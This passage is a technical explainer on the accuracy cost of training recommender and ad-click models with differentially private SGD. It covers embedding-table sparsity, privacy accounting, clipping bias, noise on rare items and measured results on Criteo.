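# The accuracy cost of training recommendation models with DP-SGD, and how to reduce it

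## Recommendation models, differential privacy and DP-SGD

Recommender systems choose which films, products, posts or advertisements to show people, and they are trained on often sensitive records of what people watched, bought, rated or clicked. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the most widely used method for training a neural network on such data with a mathematical privacy guarantee. It limits how much any one training record can change the model, then adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. The noise reduces accuracy, and the drop tends to be large for recommendation models because nearly all their parameters are in large lookup tables, where most rows are learned from only a handful of records.

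### Rankers and click predictors

A ranker orders a catalogue of items for one user. The classic method, matrix factorization, starts from a mostly empty matrix with one row per user and one column per item. It approximates this matrix by the product of two much thinner ones, which hold a short vector for each user and each item, respectively. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts the user's interest in that item. Stochastic gradient descent can learn these vectors from one interaction at a time, so DP-SGD can be applied, as in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025). Other rankers, such as the recurrent network GRU4Rec and the transformer BERT4Rec, process a user's past items in order, much as a language model processes words, and predict the next one. They need a vector for every item but not necessarily for every user,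 because the history can represent the user.

Click and conversion models estimate the probability that a given person will click a given advertisement, or make a purchase after clicking. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2023), Denison, Ghazi and colleagues trained models for both tasks, and another to predict the number of conversions after a click. The inputs are mostly categorical, such as site, campaign, device and product. Criteo, the public click dataset they used, has 26 categorical features, and each such feature generally gets its own embedding table.

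### Embedding tables and sparse gradients

Both kinds of model turn a category into numbers by looking it up in an embedding table, a matrix W with c rows (one per user, item or category value) and d columns. On paper the lookup is a matrix product. Category i becomes a vector eᵢ with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and Wᵀeᵢ is then simply row i of the table. Here is a table of four films with d = 2, and the gradient that results from a training example about film C:

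| Film | Row in the table | Gradient from the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−0.3, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.2, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| D | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

The rest of the network receives only (0.2, −0.5). Changing the rows for A, B and D would not alter the prediction, so their gradients are exactly zero. The gradient for row C is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector the lookup returned. For a feature with one value per example, a batch of n examples can therefore give a nonzero gradient to at most n rows. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, put the number of rows in the millions for recommendation systems. With a million rows and a batch of 1,024, at least about 99.9% of the rows get a zero gradient at each step. Features that take several values at once,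 such as a list of films already seen, give more rows a nonzero gradient, and a ranker whose loss scores the entire catalogue gives one to every item's row. In other cases, the gradients are usually sparse.

### What a trained recommender can leak

The usual test for leaks is a membership inference attack, in which an outsider tries to determine whether a particular user, or a single interaction between a user and an item, was in the training data. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) mounted the first such attack on recommenders in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. In a later attack, described in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker opens an empty account, notes the popular items it is offered, and checks whether a target's recommendations are closer to those items or to the target's own history. Against five types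 of recommender, this method was right 79% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Real systems may be harder to attack. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, object that current sequence models also personalize recommendations for non-members. They also report that the first attack on single interactions, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, has limited success when the attacker must keep false alarms rare. Some leaks do not come from training on user data. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, took item vectors that pretrained language models had computed from film titles and plots, embedded public titles with the same models, and matched the two sets by similarity. The right film ranked first nearly every time, and a few known ratings were then often enough to identify a user in the rating data. DP-SGD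 cannot prevent this leak, because the item vectors were not computed from user data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training procedure, not of any particular model that comes out of it. Let M be a randomized training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

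Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which Denison and colleagues set to 1/N for N training examples. The "record" can be one example or, for a user-level guarantee, everything one person contributed. At the same ε, the user-level guarantee is much stronger.

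ε is hard to interpret because it appears in an exponent, but betting odds make it easier. Suppose an attacker knows the whole dataset except for one record and has some prior belief that the record is in it. Ted's introductory blog post, *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, shows that when δ is zero, seeing the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds that the record is in the dataset by at most e^ε. This limit is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

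| Attacker's belief beforehand | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

The same inequality limits the attacks described above. If S is the set of outputs on which an attacker answers "member", the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. *RecPS* (2025), a tool for scoring privacy risk in recommenders, uses this bound to justify its scores. Against an item-based collaborative filter, the attack of Chi and colleagues caught 61.1% of members while wrongly flagging 2.5% of non-members. If the lists that users received had satisfied user-level DP with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with that false-positive rate could have caught more than 6.8% of members. With ε = 8, the limit would have been above 99.9%.

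People train at ε = 8 partly by convention. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, calls ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, and describes the latter as an undocumented but widely used goal. Both tiers assume user-level protection, or at most one example per user. There is also an empirical argument for training at ε = 8. The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker with near-total knowledge, and in the audits the guide reviews, attackers who see only the final model's predictions extract far less than the formula allows. However, those audits cover only attacks that people have tried so far. The privacy proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but its bound is very loose at ε = 8 and much tighter at ε = 1.

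### One step of DP-SGD

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave DP-SGD the form that most later work uses. They refined earlier methods of adding noise to gradient descent, applied them to deep networks and tested them on image classification. They added noise at each gradient step because one record's influence on a single step is easy to cap. They rejected the more obvious plan of training normally and adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful tight bound on how much one record can change the final weights of a deep network. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would make the model useless. Each step of DP-SGD works as follows.

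1. Pick each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N. This gives a batch of about B examples.
2. For every example i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ with respect to all the parameters. (Ordinary training needs only the batch average.)
3. Clip each gradient to length C, by replacing gᵢ with ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
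4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to the sum a random draw from N(0, σ²C²I): one independent Gaussian number for every parameter, each with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide the noisy sum by B to get g̃.
6. Update the parameters θ with learning rate η: θ ← θ − η·g̃.

Steps 3 to 5 in one line:

g̃ = (1/B) · ( Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. With σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation 0.001, which is also the most that one example can contribute to the average. The noise can therefore hide a single example's contribution, while a direction shared by hundreds of examples' gradients still stands out clearly. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every step,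 including the embedding-table rows that no example in the batch uses.

Papers often omit the division by B. Ghazi and colleagues include it in their general description of DP-SGD but leave it out of the pseudocode for their own variant. The omission is harmless if the learning rate includes the factor 1/B, because dividing by B shrinks signal and noise equally. Dividing the gradients but not the noise is an error, and with B = 1,000 it makes the noise a thousand times too strong. Denison and colleagues' short summary is easy to misread as making this error because it describes adding noise to the average of the clipped gradients, but they later say that the division applies to the noisy sum.

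The number used to divide the noisy gradient sum can also affect privacy. If B is a constant chosen without consulting the data, dividing by it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because no computation on an already private result can. Some implementations divide instead by the number of examples drawn, or by an expected batch size computed from the true size of the dataset. Either number can change when one record is added or removed. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual analysis ignores this and can then understate the leakage. Dividing by 1,001 instead of 1,000 shrinks the noise very slightly in every coordinate, and an attacker who pools enough coordinates can detect the difference. The problem grows with the number of parameters, which is a concern for models with huge embedding tables. Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations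 and found leakage above the claimed level in all of them, but they used only small datasets because a tight audit at realistic scale would take too much computation. The size of the effect in a production-size recommender is an open question.

### From noise to ε

Privacy accounting, a calculation separate from the six steps, computes ε for the whole training run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of training steps T and a chosen δ. The clipping norm C is not an input because the noise already scales with it. In practice, people choose the ε they want and solve for σ.

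Accounting has to deal with the fact that every step consults the data again. Ted's post proves the simplest rule, that two independent releases with budget ε each add up to 2ε. Adding budgets in this way over ten thousand steps would usually give a useless total. Two effects keep the sum down. An example takes part in a given step only with probability q, which dilutes what the step can reveal about it. And the privacy losses of separate steps are random quantities that partly offset one another, so the total grows roughly with the square root of T. Abadi and colleagues proved that for a target ε, within a certain range, it is enough to choose σ in proportion to

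q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with sampling rate q = 0.01, noise multiplier σ = 4, T = 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem at the time gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, while the paper's moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. The reported ε is thus an upper bound that depends partly on the proof used to compute it, and later accountants have tightened it further.

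Ponomareva and colleagues give an example closer to everyday settings, with a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Under a modern privacy accountant, one pass over the data gives ε = 0.59, and a hundred passes give ε = 4.62. These calculations assume the independent random sampling of step 1, but much software shuffles the data and cuts it into fixed-size batches. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that they, like many others, trained on shuffled data but calculated ε as if they had used independent random sampling.

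### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure for click and conversion predictors is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive (an ad that someone clicked) above a randomly chosen negative. Suppose two clicked ads score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ignored ads score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The clicked ad scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5. AUC loss is one minus AUC, here about 0.17. Denison and colleagues report an AUC loss of 0.1943 for their non-private click model on Criteo. The same change gives very different percentages on the two scales, so it matters which one a percentage refers to. A fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 is a drop of just under 4% in AUC and a rise of 15% in AUC loss.

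Experimenters usually score a ranker's lists by hiding some of each user's interactions and checking whether the model recommends those items. Recall@k is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top k recommendations. If four films are hidden and one appears in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.25, whether that film is ranked first or tenth. NDCG@10 gives more credit to items ranked higher. A relevant item at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is divided by the best possible total to give a score between 0 and 1. With a single hidden item, the score is 1 if the item is ranked first, 0.5 if third, about 0.29 if tenth, and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

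## How clipping and noise damage sparse embeddings

In DP-SGD, clipping shortens only the long gradients, which can bias the average gradient in the same direction step after step. The noise averages out to zero, but it adds variance by scattering every update around its target. Both errors occur in any model, but embedding tables suffer more than other layers because every row receives the same amount of noise, while most rows receive very little gradient to outweigh it.

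### Bias from clipping, variance from noise

Let g be the average gradient over all the training data, and P the number of parameters in the whole model. The expected squared error of DP-SGD's gradient g̃ is

E‖g̃ − g‖² = ‖clipping bias‖² + sampling variance + P·σ²C²/B².

The middle term comes from using a random batch, and ordinary training has it too. A larger clipping norm C reduces the bias but increases the noise. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026) show in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* that the length of the bias is at most the mean squared gradient length divided by C. In their convergence bound, the learning rate multiplies the noise term but not the bias term, so smaller steps reduce the harm from noise but not the bias. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) prove a matching lower bound in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, so some bias is unavoidable in the worst case.

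Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, connect this error to training progress. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η, they show that on average

loss after a step ≤ loss before − (η/2) · (‖g‖² − E‖g̃ − g‖²).

The bound guarantees progress only while the error is smaller than the gradient. As the model approaches a good fit, the gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the bound eventually stops guaranteeing progress.

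*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a small example of the bias that clipping causes even without noise. Three training examples pull a single parameter x towards targets of −3, −3 and 9, and each example's gradient is x minus its target. The best x is the mean, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and sum to zero. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks them to 1, 1 and −1, so training moves x away from the optimum until it stops at −2.5, close to the majority's target of −3. In a film's embedding row, the third example could be the one viewer whose taste differs from the rest. In the paper's other example, the targets are −3 and 3, and training can stop anywhere between −2 and 2 because the clipped gradients cancel throughout that range.

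Clipping does less harm than in these examples when it mostly changes the length of the average gradient. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) separates errors of magnitude from errors of direction because a larger learning rate can make up for a gradient that is too short, but not for one that points the wrong way. Chen and colleagues prove that if the per-example gradients are spread symmetrically around the true gradient, the clipped average still points in a useful direction. On two real datasets, they found that the gradients became roughly symmetric early in training, which may be why DP-SGD often works with a small clipping threshold C.

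Clipping can hurt particular groups even when the data as a whole is symmetric. Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on SUN397, about 87,000 photos of 397 kinds of scene, and measured how much of each class's gradient survived clipping. With a small clipping threshold C, hard classes lost far more of their gradient than easy ones, and the gap widened as privacy became stricter. Noise keeps the model from fitting the hard examples, so their gradients stay large and the same C cuts more off them, which means that the errors from noise and clipping make each other worse. Rare items in a recommender could suffer in the same way, although these experiments covered only image and text classifiers.

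Noise has one apparent advantage over bias, which is that it averages out over many steps. A lemma in *AdaCliP* (2019) makes this precise. If every step has variance v, the variance contributes to the final error in proportion to √(v/T), while the largest bias enters at full size. More steps ought to help, then. But a fixed privacy budget forces σ² to grow in proportion to T, so v/T stays the same. Substituting the formula for σ from the previous section leaves a noise contribution proportional to

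C · √(P · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε),

in which neither the batch size nor the number of steps appears. Only more examples, a larger ε, a smaller C or fewer parameters would reduce it.

An embedding table has so many parameters that the noise DP-SGD adds can be much larger than the gradient. Suppose a table has a million rows of 64 numbers each, and training uses a noise multiplier σ = 1, a clipping norm C = 1 and a batch size B = 1,000. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but there are 64 million coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 8. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. With the same settings, the noise vector in a network with 10,000 parameters would have a length of about 0.1.

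This comparison exaggerates the damage to any one prediction, because a click model reads one row per feature and noise in the other rows doesn't affect the result. Identifying which predictions suffer requires looking at the table row by row.

### Equal noise, unequal signal

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, define an effective error for each part of a model. It is the noise multiplier divided by the number of examples in a batch that are expected to use that part. Every example uses the ordinary layers, so their effective error is σ/B. An example uses row i of an embedding table only if it mentions item i. If a share pᵢ of examples do so, each of the B examples in a batch adds pᵢ to the expected count, which comes to B·pᵢ. The row's effective error is therefore

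σ / (B · pᵢ).

With σ = 1 and B = 1,000, this gives:

| Part of the model | Examples per batch that use it | Effective error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Row of a film in 10% of examples | 100 | 0.01 |
| Row of a film in 0.1% of examples | 1 | 1 |
| Row of a film in 0.001% of examples | 0.01 | 100 |

The rarest film appears in about one batch in a hundred, but its row receives noise in every batch. However, the effective error describes a single average step. Over many steps, a consistent signal accumulates faster than noise, so an effective error of 100 does not necessarily mean that the model learns nothing about the film.

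Clipping further weakens the training signal for rows that share an example with many others, because the limit C applies to the example's entire gradient, including the ordinary layers and every row the example mentions. If a viewing history contains 100 films and the gradient is spread evenly over their rows, each row's part of the clipped gradient has a norm of at most C/10. The noise on each row is as strong as if the example had mentioned only one film.

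### A row that no example uses

Ding and colleagues also describe a thought experiment. Add one extra row to the table, for an item that does not exist, and train as usual. No example ever mentions the item, so its row receives only noise. After T steps its value is

starting value + noise₁ + noise₂ + … + noise_T.

The noise moves each coordinate in a random walk. The independent draws partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting value grows with √T, where T is the number of steps. In the notation of the six-step recipe, that distance is about η·σ·C·√T/B. With η = 1, σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, it is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and a row of 64 coordinates has moved a Euclidean distance of about 0.8. If the starting value held any information, for example from an earlier model, the noise gradually obscures it.

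A rare item's embedding row receives only noise for hundreds or thousands of steps between gradients from the data. Rows for popular items receive gradients at nearly every step, so the table ends up with some well-trained rows and many noisy ones. In transformers, the uneven noise also distorts the attention scores.

Leaving out the noise on embedding rows for items missing from a batch can reveal whose data was used. Suppose that only one person in the dataset bought a certain book. Without noise on absent rows, the book's row changes during training only if that person's record is in the data. Let S be the set of trained models in which the row has changed. Without the record, the probability of S is zero, so differential privacy requires it to be at most δ with the record. The actual probability is close to one if training makes several passes over the data. Anyone who knows the row's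 starting values could then tell from the trained model that the person bought the book. Algorithms that skip rows therefore have to hide which rows they skip.

The random walk is an idealization for rankers that score the whole catalogue during training. The transformer that Ding and colleagues trained uses one embedding table for both input and output, and each training step pushes every incorrect item slightly away from the current user's history, so even a rare item's row receives some gradient. Most of that gradient teaches the model that the item is unlikely in general, and it carries little information about who would enjoy it.

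### How many mentions an item needs

We can roughly estimate when a row's signal outweighs its noise by assuming that every example that mentions item i pushes the item's row in the same direction by the same distance s. Clipping ensures that s ≤ C.

1. Out of N examples, nᵢ mention the item. Each enters a batch with probability B/N, so over T steps the row collects about nᵢ·T·B/N pushes. Their total length is nᵢ·s·T·B/N.
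2. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σC per step, and σC·√T after T steps. Over the d coordinates of the row, its length is about σC·√(d·T).
3. Dividing the signal by the noise gives nᵢ·s·B·√T / (N·σ·C·√d). The learning rate and the division by B affect both equally, so they drop out.
4. A privacy budget of (ε, δ) requires σ ≈ (B/N)·√(T·ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant. Substituting this gives

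signal-to-noise ratio ≈ nᵢ · s · ε / (C · √(d · ln(1/δ))).

Batch size and step count cancel again. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove that this is right in the limit of many steps, where the σ needed for a given budget becomes proportional to the sampling rate B/N. In that limit, larger batches reduce the sampling variance but no longer affect the privacy noise. The limit also lets us calculate the missing constant from the exact privacy formula for Gaussian noise. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the ratio above is too high by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 1 and 1.4 at ε = 8, a small correction for such a rough rule.

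*TAN Without a Burn* (2022) makes the same comparison for one example, dividing its total push by the accumulated noise in a single direction. This ratio, B·√T/(N·σ), comes to ε/√(ln(1/δ)), or about 0.27 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. It is low by design, because if one example's total push stood out clearly from the noise, an attacker could detect it and the privacy guarantee would be false. A row's ratio is this number multiplied by nᵢ·(s/C)/√d. Rare items are hard to learn privately because a row that depends on three people reveals a lot about them.

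With N = 1,000,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 64, the square root in the denominator is about 29.7. If each mention contributes the full clipping norm (s = C), an item needs about 30 mentions to reach a ratio of 1 at ε = 1. If s is only a tenth of C, because the example's gradient is spread over other rows and layers, the item needs about 300 mentions.

| Mentions of the item | ε = 1, s = C | ε = 1, s = 0.1C | ε = 8, s = C | ε = 8, s = 0.1C |
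|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.0 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 336 | 34 | 2,690 | 269 |

At a ratio of 1, the row's total movement points about 45 degrees away from the direction it would have taken based on the data alone. The angle is about 6 degrees at a ratio of 10 and about 84 degrees at 0.1, where the movement is almost pure noise. The ratio is well above 1 in every column for an item with 10,000 mentions, but below 1 in every column for an item with three, even at ε = 8.

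The ratio doesn't depend on the dataset size N, except that people usually choose a smaller δ for a larger dataset. More data helps an item only if it includes more mentions of that item. If the new data mostly adds new items with a few mentions each, as can happen when a catalogue grows, their embedding rows will be as noisy as those of the old rare items.

Noise affects a recommendation list differently from a single score. When a model scores an item by its dot product with the user's vector, only the noise along that vector affects the score. Noise in one direction is √d times smaller than the noise in the whole row, so with d = 64 the noise in a score can be as little as one eighth of the noise in the row. This helps when predicting one rating, but a ranker has to compare the item with the entire catalogue. The largest of a million independent Gaussian draws is typically almost five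 standard deviations above the mean, so among a million drifting rows, a few will match any given user very well by chance and can displace items that the model has learned properly.

Rare items remain hard to learn privately even without gradient descent. In *Private Alternating Least Squares*, Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) object to DP-SGD for matrix factorization because it needs many steps, each of which uses up some of the privacy budget. Their method needs only a few rounds. Each round computes every item's vector directly from noisy sums over the users who rated that item, so noise does not build up from one item to the next. But the noise in those sums is the same whether an item has ten raters or ten thousand, and Chien and colleagues name the heavy skew towards popular items as one of the main practical difficulties.

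### Where the rule of thumb fails

The calculation overstates the ratio by assuming that all examples mentioning an item push its row in the same direction. If they pushed in unrelated directions, their total would grow with √nᵢ, and 10,000 mentions would give a ratio of 3.4 at ε = 1 and s = C, down from 336. Real items fall somewhere in between. The calculation also ignores that pushes weaken as a row approaches a good value. For popular items, later gradients pull the row back when noise moves it away from that value, so the noise in the row eventually stops accumulating. A rare item's row gets too few gradients for this correction.

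The formula for σ also has limits. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both state it with the condition that ε is at most a constant times (B/N)²·T, which rules out very short runs with small batches. *TAN Without a Burn* finds the underlying approximation very close for σ ≥ 2, but below that it becomes too optimistic. For the Google guide's example in the previous section, where σ = 1, the formula without its constant gives ε = 0.26 for one pass and 2.6 for a hundred, about half the accountant's figures. The table above is therefore too optimistic by roughly a factor of two at σ = 1. Batch size also stops cancelling out in this range, where Räisä and colleagues find that small batches lead to more privacy noise than large ones.

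Training also needs a minimum number of steps, regardless of how the noise adds up. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-100 for a fixed number of passes, the accumulated noise σ·√T was nearly the same over a wide range of batch sizes at low ε, as the formula predicts. Accuracy still dropped when the batches were so large that training took fewer than about 20 steps.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. The popular optimizer Adam divides each coordinate's update by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual gradient size. In an unused row this estimate reflects only noise, so each coordinate drifts by roughly η·√T however small σ is. The dependence on ε also changes. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) shows that the error left after long training with DP-SGD grows as 1/ε² when ε is small, which fits a signal-to-noise ratio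 proportional to ε. A variant that uses only the sign of each noisy coordinate outperforms DP-SGD when ε is below a threshold. In tests with logistic regression on film reviews, the threshold was higher when smaller batches made the gradients noisier before any privacy noise was added.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

DP-SGD might be a wasteful algorithm for sparse gradients, and theoretical results partly settle whether it is. General bounds for private training grow as a power of the number of parameters. In an early result motivated by language models and recommenders, *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Mironov and Hejazinia, 2021) proved a bound that grows only with the logarithm of that number. Its algorithm privately selects the largest gradient coordinates and adds noise only to those. The proof assumes that each gradient coordinate is bounded and that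 the dataset splits into equal groups whose summed gradients are sparse, for instance because one user's examples keep mentioning the same items.

Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients*, dropped both assumptions and required only that each example's own gradient is sparse. Most of their analysis concerns a simpler task, estimating the average of N vectors of length at most 1 under (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Each vector has P coordinates, of which at most k are nonzero. An average gradient is exactly such an average, and known arguments carry the lower bounds over to training. Up to constants, the best possible error lies between

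min{ 1, (k·ln(1/δ))^¼ / √(ε·N), √(P·ln(1/δ)) / (ε·N) }

and the same expression with an extra factor of (ln(P/k))^¼ in the middle term. The last term is the error from adding noise to every coordinate and doing nothing else, and it matches the noise contribution derived earlier for DP-SGD. The number of parameters enters it as a square root. In the middle term it enters only through the fourth root of a logarithm, or not at all.

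These values assume a million examples that each use one row of 64 numbers, with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and all constants set to one. The errors are fractions of the maximum gradient norm.

| Rows in the table | Noise on every coordinate | Best known method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

The smallest table has so much data per row that sparsity gives no advantage in the worst case. For the largest, plain noise produces more than 25 times the error of the best known method, so almost all of that error is avoidable in principle. At about 30 million examples, sparsity also stops helping the million-row table in the worst case. The missing constants could shift all these figures, so the trend across table sizes is more reliable than any single figure.

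One method behind the upper bounds adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, as DP-SGD does, and then replaces the result with the nearest vector whose absolute values add up to at most √k. Every average of k-sparse vectors of length at most 1 meets that condition, so the true average is never excluded. The replacement sets most of the small coordinates to zero, including nearly all those that contain only noise. It uses no private data beyond the noisy vector, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The remaining error depends on the largest single noise coordinate, which grows very slowly with the size of the table, rather than on the total length of the noise.

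The same operation also shrinks or removes weak but genuine signals, which introduces a new bias. Repeated at every training step, this bias would do the same lasting damage as clipping bias. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues reduce it by choosing batch sizes at random and combining estimates from whole and half batches so that much of the bias cancels. With this correction, they get nearly optimal bounds for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. For non-convex models, such as neural recommenders and matrix factorization, they prove a weaker bound that is also almost independent of table size, but there is no evidence that it is the best possible. The methods also require knowing k in advance.

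In the proof of the lower bound, the hardest dataset consists of separate groups of examples, each with k coordinates to itself. A group contains about √(k·ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which is 30 for the values used here. In a recommender, these groups would be items with 30 mentions each. The rule of thumb also gave a ratio of 1 at 30 mentions for s = C, but it was derived only for DP-SGD, while the proof covers every private algorithm, provided δ is somewhat smaller than 1/N. The unavoidable part of the loss arises because no such algorithm can reliably estimate the average for groups of that size or smaller in the worst case. However, the proof assumes that data for one group is useless for learning about another. Real films share genres, actors and audiences, so a model that learns about a rare film from popular ones can do better than this bound suggests.

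## Measured accuracy loss at different privacy budgets

The measured drop in accuracy varies widely with the task. A click model's AUC fell by about 0.01 at a loose budget of ε = 50, while the loss of a model that predicts purchase counts nearly doubled at ε = 0.5. Results for ranking models are harder to summarize because the drop depends on the model, the user and how experimenters score the ranked lists.

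### Click and conversion models

Denison and colleagues ran the first systematic test of DP-SGD on advertising models. They trained a click model with about 78 million parameters on the public Criteo dataset of around 40 million examples, keeping the most recent tenth for testing, and two conversion models on proprietary data. Each result is an average over five runs, and the privacy guarantee is example-level. The percentages are increases in loss relative to a non-private model.

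| ε | Clicks: rise in AUC loss | Clicks: AUC | Conversions: rise in AUC loss | Conversion counts: rise in Poisson loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.11% | 0.774 | 9.99% | 97.04% |
| 1 | 13.58% | 0.779 | 9.51% | 85.71% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 0.789 | 8.55% | 68.19% |
| 5 | 7.40% | 0.791 | 7.84% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 6.27% | 0.794 | 7.28% | 60.64% |
| 30 | 5.67% | 0.795 | 6.45% | 46.00% |
| 50 | 5.56% | 0.795 | 5.84% | 41.20% |
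| No privacy | 0 | 0.806 | 0 | 0 |

The AUC column is calculated from the non-private AUC loss of 0.1943. The private click model misorders about three more pairs in every hundred than the non-private one at ε = 0.5, and about one more at ε = 50. Repeated runs with large batches varied by only about 0.0003, so even the smaller gap is not due to chance. The click model may lose this little accuracy because it can still use 13 numeric features, which need no embedding rows, and category values that appear in many examples.

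The much worse percentages for conversion counts are on a different scale. The Poisson loss is exp(f) − y·f, where y is the true count and exp(f) the predicted one. This formula omits the term log(y!), which would add the same amount to the private and non-private losses. Including it would therefore shrink the percentage, unless nearly all counts are 0 or 1, where the term is zero. The Poisson loss also penalizes predictions that are too high or too low overall, which AUC ignores.

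That difference matters commercially because an advertiser might bid the value of a click times the predicted probability of one. Halving every predicted probability would halve every bid but leave AUC unchanged. Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025), in *CriteoPrivateAds*, consider AUC less relevant for bidding models than calibration, the sum of the predictions divided by the sum of the true labels. Denison and colleagues report only AUC for clicks, and a drop of 0.01 does not correspond to a fixed loss of revenue. Sebbar and colleagues also object that the meanings of the 39 features in the older public Criteo data are undisclosed, so nobody can use it to test private training under browser rules that withhold particular features.

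### Why some loss remains at ε = 50

At ε = 50, the click model still has about a third of the accuracy loss it had at ε = 0.5, and the loss barely changes beyond ε = 10. The conversion model still has more than half of its ε = 0.5 loss at ε = 50.

One reason is that ε = 50 still requires substantial noise. The published settings for the click model (batches of 65,536, 150 passes over about 32 million training examples) give roughly 73,000 steps. For these settings, a standard approximation to the privacy accounting gives a noise multiplier σ of about 5.3 at ε = 0.5 and a little under 0.5 at ε = 50. Raising the budget a hundredfold therefore cuts the noise only about elevenfold, because ε rises very steeply once σ falls below 1.

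By the signal-to-noise calculation from the previous section, the remaining accuracy loss falls mainly on rare category values. If an example's gradient is spread evenly over its 26 embedding rows, each row gets at most a fifth of the clipping norm. In a table with 64 columns, a category value then needs about 35 mentions for its signal to match the noise at ε = 50, and about 400 at ε = 0.5. Values with only a handful of mentions can't be learned at either budget. Training for longer at the same σ doesn't necessarily help. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on test loss whose privacy-noise term grows with the square root of the number of steps.

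Clipping bias also remains, since a larger ε doesn't remove it unless the clipping norm C rises too. Denison and colleagues tuned C separately for each ε, but for simplicity they kept most other settings fixed, including a learning rate of 0.01. In their preliminary comparison, a rate of 0.1 worked better at large ε. The non-private model was also trained with a different optimizer and much smaller batches. Some of the 5.56% may therefore come from the training recipe rather than from privacy. Training with the private recipe but without clipping or noise would separate the two effects, but Denison and colleagues report no such run.

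### Four rankers on films and businesses

Parsarad and Wagner's *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* is the broadest comparison for rankers. They trained four kinds of model. SVD is matrix factorization fitted to ratings. BPR (Bayesian personalized ranking) is matrix factorization trained to give an item the user chose a higher score than one the user did not choose. NCF (neural collaborative filtering) combines matrix factorization with a small neural network. The VAE (variational autoencoder) compresses a user's history into a short code and reconstructs the history from that code.

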